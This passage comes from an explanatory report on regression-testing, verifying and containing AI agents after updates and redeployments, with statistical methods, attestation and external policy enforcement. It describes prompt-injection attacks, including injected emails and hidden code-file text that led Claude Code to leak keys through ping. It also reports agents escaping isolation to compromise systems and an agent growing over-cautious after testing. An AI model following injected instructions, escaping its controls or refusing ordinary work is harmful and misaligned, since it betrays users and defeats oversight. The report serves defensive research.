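2. She collects attacks, such as emails that tell the agent to forward messages, and ordinary tasks, such as answering a customer.
3. Before she sees any results, she decides how much worse the new version may be.
4. She runs both versions on the same attacks and tasks, using a fake mail server so that no real message goes out.
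5. She compares the two results for each attack and each task.
6. If the new version is worse than her limit allows, or if the test was too small to tell, she keeps the old one.

Whoever decides on the release has to set the limit for an acceptable result before the test, because a bad result is easy to excuse once a new version is ready and people want it. If the new version changes both the model and the harness, the test can still show whether to release it, but not which change caused a failure.

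The ordinary tasks matter because an agent that refuses everything would resist every attack. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to check what customers ask its agents and what the agents answer. In one comparison, adding a list of forbidden requests to the filter's list of permitted ones reduced the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%. It also raised the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%, which a test consisting only of attacks would not have shown.

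### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the new version resists 300 attacks out of 300. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If a test produces no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the upper bound on the failure rate. With only 50 attacks, that bound is almost 6%.

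Whether a 1% attack success rate is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each injected email has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Comparing two versions takes more runs, because both results contain random variation. Say the old version fails in 2% of attacks and the owner wants to notice if the new one fails in 5%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the test's *power*). The standard formula gives the number of runs for each version:

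```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585
```

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk in a two-sided test, which looks for improvements as well as losses. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference she wants to detect, so detecting a small difference takes a very large sample.

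| Old version fails | New version fails | Runs per version (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 135 |
| 2% | 5% | 585 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 20% | 23% | 2,940 |

An owner with a few dozen test emails can therefore detect a collapse in security, but will probably miss a modest loss.

The formula assumes that each version gets its own attacks. Giving both versions the same attacks usually provides stronger evidence from the same number of runs. Here is an invented result for 600 attacks:

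| | New version resists | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version resists | 565 | 23 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 7 |

The old version failed 12 times (2%) and the new one 30 times (5%). Both versions had the same result on 572 attacks, so only the other 28 help to tell them apart. The new version alone failed 23 of these, and the old version alone failed 5. If the versions were equally secure, each of the 28 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 1,100 tests. If the owner compared only the totals, 12 and 30, a difference this large would seem to happen by chance about once in 200 tests.

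It is safer to release a new version only if the whole confidence interval for the increase in failures lies below the limit. A finding of no significant difference is not enough, because a small test rarely detects one, and accepting that result gives people a reason to test less. In the example, the increase is 3 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 4.7, so a limit of 1 point would block the release.

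*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) calls a result inconclusive when the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable increases. The old version then stays in use, as it would after a rejection, but the log records the two outcomes separately. Testers may add runs only if their original plan allowed for it or their statistical method corrects for repeated looks at the data. Otherwise they could keep adding runs until a bad version passed by chance.

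### Repeating one attack

All of these calculations assume independent runs. Running 30 attacks ten times each does not produce 300 independent runs, even though a language model can respond differently each time, because an attack that fails the first time is likely to fail the other nine times for the same reason.

In the extreme case, every attack either always works or never works. The 300 runs then provide only 30 independent results, and the upper bound after zero failures is 9.5% instead of 1%. Real attacks are usually in between. Ten runs of one email provide good evidence about that email, which is useful if an attacker is likely to send it repeatedly, but little evidence about an email that uses a different trick.

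The same problem arises when several test cases share a conversation, a user or a set of saved notes. Lonkar recommends sampling whole groups of such cases, and ODCV-Bench similarly resamples whole scenarios to compute its confidence intervals. If the mail agent's owner can do 600 runs, she will usually learn more about the agent's general resistance from 600 different attacks run once each than from 60 attacks run ten times each.

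Attacks in a test set may be more alike than they look. Pal and colleagues built a benchmark that includes 448 attack messages from only six families, such as impersonating someone in authority. They made most of the messages by filling in templates with different addresses, names and amounts. A filter that handles one message in a family well is more likely to handle the rest, so the messages provide fewer than 448 independent tests.

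### Fixed attacks and fresh ones

A fixed set of attacks lets the owner compare results from one release to the next, but it becomes less informative over time because developers see which attacks succeed and fix the weaknesses behind them. Lonkar argues that once a test result has influenced the new version, that test is no longer fresh evidence about it. The developer then needs new test cases or a statistical method that accounts for the reuse. Keeping the test cases secret isn't enough if the developer still learns the score after every attempt.

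Attacks can also fit one model too closely, as Mitra found with the Gemma generations, so the owner needs both a fixed set of attacks and newly generated ones. The fixed set shows whether old holes have reopened, and the new attacks can reveal holes specific to the new version. For a fair comparison, she should give the same attacker the same number of attempts against each version. If she generated attacks only against the new version and replayed them on the old one, the new version would look worse because the attacks were made for it. Since the attacker will produce different texts for each version, she should pair the results by goal, such as "get the agent to forward ten messages".

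Pal and colleagues used six language models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, as automated attackers against their filter. They gave the attackers different amounts of information about the filter and let them retry after a failure. Even when the attackers had the exact list of permitted requests, the filter blocked more than 85% of the attacks from the most capable model. It blocked at least 90% in all other cases.

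The attacker models' safety training made them refuse to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks. A team that relies on commercial models to write attacks may therefore get fewer and milder ones than a determined criminal would write, so its results may not show the worst case.

### Tests that change the agent

An agent with memory can learn from the test itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that one agent became over-cautious after repeated tests. A single case doesn't show how common this is, but it is plausible, since the learned defence that Noor and Jiang studied also produced overly broad rules after an attack. A test could also make an agent less cautious if the agent saved a note during a successful attack and followed it later.

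The simplest precaution is to test disposable copies. The owner starts each run with a fresh copy of the same saved agent, including its memory, and deletes that copy afterwards. The agent that goes into use has then never seen the test, and the runs can't influence each other through shared notes. To learn how an agent changes over a long series of attacks, the owner can run the whole series on one copy, but should then count it as one run.

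### How Uber releases a new filter policy

Uber's filter uses the same language model for every agent and a separate policy for each. A policy consists of four lists: what users may ask, what they may not ask, what the agent may answer and what it may not answer. Most updates change these lists but not the model.

Nobody edits a policy that is in use. Developers copy its source lists and edit the copy, and the software then saves the result as a frozen snapshot that later edits can't affect. The snapshot goes through these stages:

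1. It has to pass tests on three pools of examples. The "golden" pool contains clear cases that every version must handle, the adversarial pool contains attacks and borderline requests, and the production pool comes from real traffic.
2. An independent person reviews it.
3. It runs in *shadow mode*, where it judges a sample of live messages without blocking any. Developers compare its decisions with those of the active policy.
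4. It starts blocking messages for real, but only in a limited rollout.
5. It becomes the active policy. If the rollout reveals a regression, the previous snapshot stays in place or comes back.

Pal and colleagues set thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed that a candidate must meet in all three pools. They publish only the speed threshold, which requires 90% of the filter's calls to take less than 100 milliseconds. They report that in production the filter blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should block. These are results rather than release thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much worse a candidate could be and still pass.

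The team divides its examples in advance into one group for developing a policy and another for testing it. All variants of an attack campaign go into the same group, as do near-duplicates and related conversations. In a smaller experiment with this method, the team split its benchmark into thirds and improved the list of permitted requests twice, testing each version on a third that had not influenced it.

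| Version of the list | Bad messages let through | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Second | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Third | 2.7% | 3.9% |

Each third has roughly 330 messages of each kind. The fall from 11.5% to 5.1% is probably real, but the fall from 5.1% to 2.7% is a difference of about eight messages and could be chance. Each version was also tested on different messages, so the comparison is unpaired. Running all three versions on the final third, which had not influenced any of them, would have given better evidence with almost no extra work.

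The process covers updates to the filter, not to the agents behind it. The evaluation concerns users who attack an agent directly, and the filter doesn't inspect the agent's tool calls, so the mail agent still needs testing with injected emails. But the same stages would work for agents. In shadow mode, a new version of the mail agent could read real mail and propose actions while the harness blocked all of them.

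### Updates that an agent proposes for itself

A regression test is only reliable if its scoring is accurate. Uber's team uses a stronger language model to judge unlabelled production messages without seeing the filter's decision. People then check the cases where the two models disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

Testing is harder when an agent proposes changes to its own prompts, memory or tools, because an update may change how its answers look without making them better, and an automatic evaluator may prefer the new style. Lonkar proposes a test that such updates must pass, called Evidence-Governed Evolution. It freezes the proposed update and compares it with the current version on fresh samples. The update must be clearly better at one goal chosen in advance and must not lose more than a set margin on any protected ability. It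 must also pass mandatory checks, for example on tool permissions, and high scores can't make up for failing one.

To correct for a biased evaluator, the gate scores a second sample twice, once with the everyday evaluator and once with a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of people. The difference shows how much the evaluator flatters the update. The gate then calculates a cautious estimate:

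```
lower bound = (measured improvement − sampling error)
              − (measured flattery + sampling error)
```

It adopts the update only if this lower bound reaches the required improvement.

Lonkar tested the idea in a simulation with random numbers and no real agent. Each campaign had ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. A good update raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. The required improvement was 0.05. The "naive" rule used the same statistics as the gate but treated the evaluator's scores as correct.

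| Evaluator's bias | Campaigns where the naive rule adopted a harmful update | Campaigns where the gate did | Good updates the gate turned down (5,000 samples) | Good updates the gate turned down (20,000 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 47.4% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 23.8% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 of 3,000 | 34.3% | 0% |

The naive rule's failure follows from the numbers Lonkar chose. With a bias of 0.25, a harmful update seems to improve the score by 0.15, well above the required 0.05. With a bias of 0.10, it seems to change nothing, so the naive rule rejects it. In the three campaigns without harm at the highest bias, all ten updates were probably good, since the chance of that is 1 in 1,024.

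With 5,000 samples of each kind for every measure, the gate rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates, whereas the naive rule accepted all of them. Lonkar doesn't explain why the share rejected varied with the bias, which the gate is supposed to cancel out. With 20,000 samples the gate accepted every good update, but few owners could run that many tests, or pay people to score them, for a change to a prompt.

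The gate needs many samples partly because it tests many updates in a row. If each harmful update had a 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 got through. The gate therefore allows each new update a smaller chance of passing by luck, proportional to 1/j² for the j-th update, which keeps the total below 5% however many updates the agent proposes. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, a single test needs 84,564 samples for the first update and 231,929 for the hundredth.

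The correction also fails if the second sample doesn't represent the real test. In another simulation, the evaluator's bias was 0.25 in the test but 0.05 in the second sample. Harmful updates still seemed to improve the score by 0.10 after the correction, and at least one passed the gate in each of the 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 samples.

Lonkar's proposal compares the protected abilities of each new release with those of a fixed reference version. If each release were compared only with the one before and allowed to be 1 point worse, ten releases could lose 10 points without any of them failing the test. Replacing the reference version requires a separate test, and any loss that test allows counts towards the total. An owner can use this method without the rest of the proposal by keeping one old version and testing every new release against it.

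After a new version passes the test, Lonkar recommends a limited trial with fixed conditions for stopping it. The agent must not change itself during the trial, because the version in use would then no longer be the one that passed. For agents that can alter records, shadow mode or human approval of each action may be safer than a live trial, since restoring the old version can't undo what the new one has done.

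### When EU law requires a new assessment

Legal requirements also affect the decision to release a new version of some systems. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include safety components of some regulated products and systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as filtering job applications. An ordinary office mail agent probably wouldn't be high-risk.

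The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a high-risk AI system that has been through a conformity assessment to undergo a new one after a "substantial modification". This applies even if the provider doesn't plan to distribute the modified system and only the current user keeps using it. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example and also mentions a change in the system's intended purpose. Neither passage sets a numerical limit, such as a rise in failures from 2% to 5%. A regression test can help a provider judge whether a change affects compliance, but it doesn't settle whether the change legally counts as a substantial modification.

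If a system continues to learn after release, changes to it don't count as a substantial modification when the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. An agent that adapts its memory within documented limits might qualify for this exception. The exception may not cover a provider's planned switch to a new model, because replacing a model is different from letting a system keep learning.

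For most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the provider carries out the new assessment itself. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, for example when the provider has not fully applied the relevant technical standards.

The EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The regulation did not change or postpone the Act's rule on substantial modification, but that rule will have little practical effect until the requirements that an assessment checks come into force.

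High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An update can therefore bring an older agent under these rules, and its provider would then have to complete a full conformity assessment.

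## Verifying the state of a redeployed agent

A test result applies only to the exact version tested. If the mail agent's owner later starts the agent on another machine and one of its protections is missing there, the result no longer applies. After a redeployment, she therefore has to compare each part of the running agent with the version she tested.

### A signed list of expected parts

The owner makes a list of the agent's parts as soon as a version passes its tests. For each file, she records a *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents. Any edit produces a different hash, so she can compare two copies without reading them. For settings and permissions, she records the values. She then signs the list with a digital key that the agent can't reach, so any later change to the list invalidates the signature. An outdated list still has a valid signature, so she needs a separate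 record of which list is current.

Suppose she moves the agent to a new computer and makes the comparison:

| Part | Expected | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name | Same name | Match |
| System prompt | Hash | Same hash | Match |
| Rule file | Hash | Same hash | Match |
| Tool descriptions | Hash | Same hash | Match |
| Tool restrictions | Shell blocked | No restriction | Missing |
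| Mail credential | Read and send only | Read and send only | Match |
| Network policy | Mail server and model provider only | Same two addresses | Match |
| Monitoring | Log entries arrive | Log entries arrive | Match |

The rule file contains the sentence "Never use the shell", and the matching hash shows that the move didn't change it. But the setting that blocks the shell was in another folder, which she forgot to copy, so the new harness started with its defaults. She would notice nothing in ordinary use, because the model reads the rule and normally follows it. If a prompt injection in an email led the model to break the rule, the harness would run the shell command.

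Comparing only the rule files would have missed this. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness record a map from each rule to the control that enforces it. In the mail agent's map, "Never use the shell" would point to the block in the harness settings, while "Send nothing outside the company" would have no control next to it. A program can then look up every control in the map and report any that are missing. It should read the settings the harness has loaded, which can differ from the file on disk. Trying a harmless shell command would confirm that the block works.

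*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that makes part of this comparison before every run. It checks the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt, and blocks the agent from starting if any of them differs. It doesn't check the program files, the container (the package in which the software runs) or the host machine. It makes the comparison inside the same process, without a signature, so an intruder who controlled that process could falsify the result.

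*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) protects tool definitions with a keyed hash, which only someone with a secret key can compute. An attacker who edits a tool's description therefore can't produce a matching hash for the new version.

### Rules that no setting can enforce

Many entries in a rule-to-control map would be blank. Yan (2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, found in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* that 84 to 96% of the security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files lacked a matching control. Developers use these files to write instructions for Claude Code.

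Yan's software extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" or "must", and a language model classified 870 of them as security rules. For each rule, the model judged whether Claude Code's documentation describes a built-in control that could enforce all of it without extra code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 passages.

| Who judged, and how strictly | Rules with a matching control | Rules without one |
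|---|---|---|
| Language model, all 870 rules | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| One practitioner, loose standard | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Both practitioners, strict standard | 4.4% | 95.6% |

The strict estimate is the most reliable. The practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security-related, but only about 35% of the language model's matches were correct according to their final labels. The model often matched a rule to a command that Claude Code could block without accounting for a condition in the rule. A permission setting can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but it can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because it doesn't inspect the contents of a commit.

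Yan compared the rules with Claude Code's documentation, not with each project's settings, so the share of unprotected rules could be lower or higher than Yan's figures of 84 to 96%. It could be lower because some teams may enforce a rule with their own script or a secret scanner, and higher because others may never have switched on a control that exists.

The result also depends on which files and rules Yan's software found. In an audit of 50 files, it found 63 of 95 security rules. Most of the projects were new, and 58% had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. In a second collection of files, the language model found matching controls for 25.1% of rules, though no human checked that figure. It is safe to conclude that most such rules have no matching control, but the exact share is uncertain.

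A rule's wording doesn't show whether a control backs it. Yan suggests that agents display that information next to each rule. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* compares seven ways of instructing the agent, including how much authority each one carries, but a developer has to look up the comparison. If no control can back a rule, the owner has to rely on behavioural tests after a redeployment.

### Keeping a record of every transfer

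A comparison at startup also covers only that moment. An hour later, compaction may have dropped a rule, or a rollback may have restored a used approval. Shah and Kathrotia's answer is *state-transfer auditing*, in which the harness writes a record whenever it moves information into or out of the prompt, the session history, the memory or the outside environment. Each record contains:

- the type of transfer, the session, the step and the time
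- who acted, for whom and under which approval, including how often the agent has already used that approval
- the source material, identified by hashes and labelled by trustworthiness and confidentiality
- the resulting material, with the same information and a pointer to the full text
- the checks the harness ran, their results, the rules in force and, where relevant, the map from rules to controls
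- for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the saved states and of the model server's cache

Each record also includes the hash of the previous one, so deleting or editing a record breaks the chain.

Many of the checks are exact comparisons, which need no model. Others depend on meaning:

| Transfer | Exact check | Check that needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Loading rules, tools and memories | Do the hashes match, and does each rule have its control? | None |
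| Compaction | Are names and identifiers still there? | Does a reworded rule still mean the same? |
| Saving a memory | Where did the content come from? | How much authority should the note have? |
| Action | Is there a valid approval, and has the agent already used it? | What would the action cause? |
| Rollback | Do the saved states and the cache belong together? | None |
| Passing work to another agent | Does the other agent get only permissions that the first one has? | None |

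Checks that need a model are slower, and injected text can mislead the model. To limit this risk, Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the user's rules before the agent reads any outside material. Injected text then can't alter the list of rules that the summary must preserve.

The evaluation of the method used 240 scripted runs, half normal and half with a deliberate fault. The faults fell into six groups of 20, including dropped rules, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. The evaluation compared the method with a log of tool calls and an ordinary trace in OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does.

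| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The exact checks missed ten faulty runs, all involving a reworded rule, and the model checks caught eight of them. Information about where material came from mattered most for locating the cause. The method identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs without that information, compared with 65.0% without the approval and cache records.

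The comparison favours the new method, because the researchers injected the kinds of fault its records were designed to reveal. An ordinary log that doesn't record how often the agent uses an approval can't show that it used one twice. The results are good evidence that these fields are necessary for finding such faults, but they don't show how many faults the method would find in real use. Shah and Kathrotia have yet to test it with live models in production.

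The exact checks take little time or storage. Recording a transfer typically took 12 to 22 microseconds, or 82 for compaction, and a thousand records take up about half a megabyte.

### Signed evidence from the hardware

A compromised harness could write false transfer records, and Shah and Kathrotia's design does not cover that case. The signed list has a similar weakness if the comparison runs on a machine the attacker controls. Attestation addresses this by having the hardware measure the software.

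It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated area of a computer that even the operating system can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the procedure, which in outline works like this:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads into the isolated area.
2. The person checking the agent sends a random number.
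3. The hardware signs a report containing the hash and the random number, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The person checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one and confirms that the report contains the new random number.

The random number prevents someone from presenting a genuine but old report.

A successful login to the mail service is much weaker evidence, because it proves only that the redeployed mail agent has the key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid identity credentials while running a compromised model.

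Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested attestation on OpenClaw agents in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. To let a user verify that a safety filter had run before the agent answered, their software put a hash of the question and answer into the signed report. The check detected altered filter code in all 10 attempts, altered reports in all 100 attempts, and altered answers in all 100 attempts.

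Filtering and answering took 25 to 38% longer than without the isolated area. The rented computer cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, because the filter's whole software environment had to fit in memory. A company might accept the delay and expense for an important agent, but the owner of a mail agent might not.

In the same experiment, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe content, and its report would have been equally valid for the 46% it missed. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a filter ran as proof of safety. The report also doesn't measure the agent behind the filter, and the developer can keep that agent private. If the agent could run commands inside the isolated area, it might bypass the filter.

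*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a broader report that includes the model, the data, the agent's and the user's policies, and the result. But even a complete match shows only that the agent consists of the expected parts. If the model was easy to trick when the owner made the list, an identical copy is just as easy to trick.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) instead certifies whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its job. This is closer to what an owner wants to know, but it can reveal only violations that the limits cover.

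### Detecting changes to a hosted model

Attestation of the owner's machine doesn't cover a model that runs on someone else's machine. The agents in Jin and colleagues' experiment used GPT-5.1 through OpenAI's servers, so the owner's hardware could confirm which software sent the requests, but not which weights produced the answers. Customers can't download a closed model's weights and hash them, so the "Model" row in the signed list contains only a name.

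The model served under a given name can change without notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on X ran with altered system prompts. In the same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the worst point, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

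Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes using prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost equally likely. A model gives each token a score, and a setting called the *temperature* determines how strongly it favours the highest one. If only two tokens matter, the probability of the first is

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))
```

where d is its lead over the other token and T is the temperature. With a tie, d is 0 and p is 50%. Suppose a small change to the weights raises d to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it jumps to 99%. If one token had been far ahead from the start, the same small change would have had no visible effect.

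To find such prompts, the researchers send many random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. They then record how often each answer occurs and repeat the measurement later. Finding the prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services tested. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the model's answers. The researchers tried it on 131 services offering 78 models.

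Another method uses *log probabilities*, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that they can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, supplied them.

A detected change may come from new hardware or a different compiler rather than a loss of security, so the owner should treat it as a reason to repeat her behavioural tests. She has to make the first measurement when she tests the agent. If she waits until after the redeployment, she can only detect later changes.

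A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by running the advertised model locally and calculating how improbable each of the service's answers would be for that model. It first adjusts for differences in temperature, then counts the answers that remain very improbable. With 200 requests, it wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the substitution in at least 69% of trials in 13 of 16 test settings.

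The method did worst in a setting that matters for updates. When a tenth of the answers came from the previous version of the same model, running on the developer's own platform with default settings, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. With a quarter of the answers replaced and 200 requests, it detected the substitution only 7% of the time. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

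*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could evade detection by recognising unusual test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. Random inputs like those used by Chauvin and colleagues might be easy to recognise, so their method is better suited to detecting accidents and unannounced updates than deliberate fraud.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

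If the owner can't verify the model, she can try to make the agent's security depend less on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues for this approach. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

In this design, the model can only request actions, and a *reference monitor* checks each request against a policy before permitting or rejecting it. The monitor, the policy and the software beneath them form the *trusted computing base*, the part of the system that has to work correctly. It should be small, and the model must not be able to change or bypass it.

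The researchers' main reason is that persistent attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that depend on a model distinguishing instructions from data. In one of the 11 real attacks they examined, hidden text in a code file got Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out through `ping`. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data, but allowed `ping` without asking. A network filter that blocked unknown destinations could have stopped the leak even after the model followed the attacker's instructions.

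Because the monitor's guarantees don't assume anything about the model, they still hold if the provider has secretly replaced it.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the idea to Kubernetes, a system that runs and manages programs across many machines. Its seven-layer design assumes that an attacker already fully controls the agent. Generated code runs in isolated sandboxes, and the network blocks all connections except a few permitted ones, such as those to the model provider and to a gateway that checks tool calls.

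One sample policy forbids agents from deleting applications, reducing them to zero running copies or changing certain protected areas. The central Kubernetes server enforces the policy on every request, so it applies even if an agent steals a key and bypasses the gateway. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the design stops attacks or how much it slows agents down, so the design only illustrates how such enforcement could work.

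A redeployment could also stop an outside control from applying to an agent without changing the control. The sample policy, for example, applies to agents based on the area of the system where their accounts are registered. If someone redeployed an agent with an account in another area, the policy would remain in place with the same hash but would no longer apply to that agent. The signed list should therefore include the account name as well as the policy.

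### Actions that the policy permits

Outside controls can reject only what their policy forbids. The Kubernetes policy prevents an agent from reducing an application to zero copies, but not from reducing it from 50 copies to one, which could also make it unusable. A mail service could enforce "Send nothing outside the company" by rejecting outside addresses, but it would still let the agent send the salary list to the wrong colleague.

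*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this limit. Enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy expresses what the user wanted, and an agent's tasks change too often for one fixed policy. The researchers want software to derive a policy from each request and formally verify it, but they describe this as unsolved. Yan found that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce fewer than one in twenty of the rules developers had written, under the strict standard, which suggests how large the gap is today.

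The trusted parts can also fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running internal evaluations with weaker model safeguards than usual, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers argue that the trusted parts must withstand attacks by the model itself, but the incident also shows that it is dangerous to relax the model's safeguards on the assumption that isolation is enough.

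Controls outside the model also need updates. OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings was one such control, and it failed because new releases added settings that the list did not cover. An owner should therefore record each control's version in the signed list and test the control after every change, as she does with the model.

Despite these objections, when a rule can be stated exactly, such as a ban on using the shell, a control outside the model is more dependable than a sentence in the prompt. But when a decision depends on the meaning of a message or the purpose of a request, the protection still relies partly on the model's judgement, which the owner has to keep testing.

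### Protecting what the agent remembers

Memory is harder to verify than the rest of the agent, and developers of defences have mostly neglected it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and rated 12 proposed defences on ten properties. Its table also counts defences that address a property only partly.

| Property | Defences, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Control over tool calls | 11 |
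| Isolation of untrusted input | 6 |
| Ability to express detailed policies | 6 |
| Records for auditors | 4 |
| Compatibility with existing systems | 4 |
| Containment while the agent runs | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 |
| Recovery after an incident | 2 |
| Verified origin of tools and plugins | 1 |
| Protection of memory against tampering | 0 |

The survey covers papers up to March 2026 and uses the 12 defences as representative examples, so the zero doesn't mean that nobody has worked on the problem. For example, Lin and colleagues' *SAFEHARNESS*, which was not among the 12, includes a protected memory. But the contrast with control over tool calls is large enough to show where researchers have focused.

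Memory doesn't fit easily into a signed list because the agent is supposed to change it. The harness could sign a hash of the memory when the agent shuts down, and the owner could check the memory against that hash when the agent starts on the new machine. This would reveal tampering during the move, but not a harmful note that the agent had saved earlier, such as the false exception for an outside address, because the hash would already cover that note. The owner could detect it only from a record of where the note came from.
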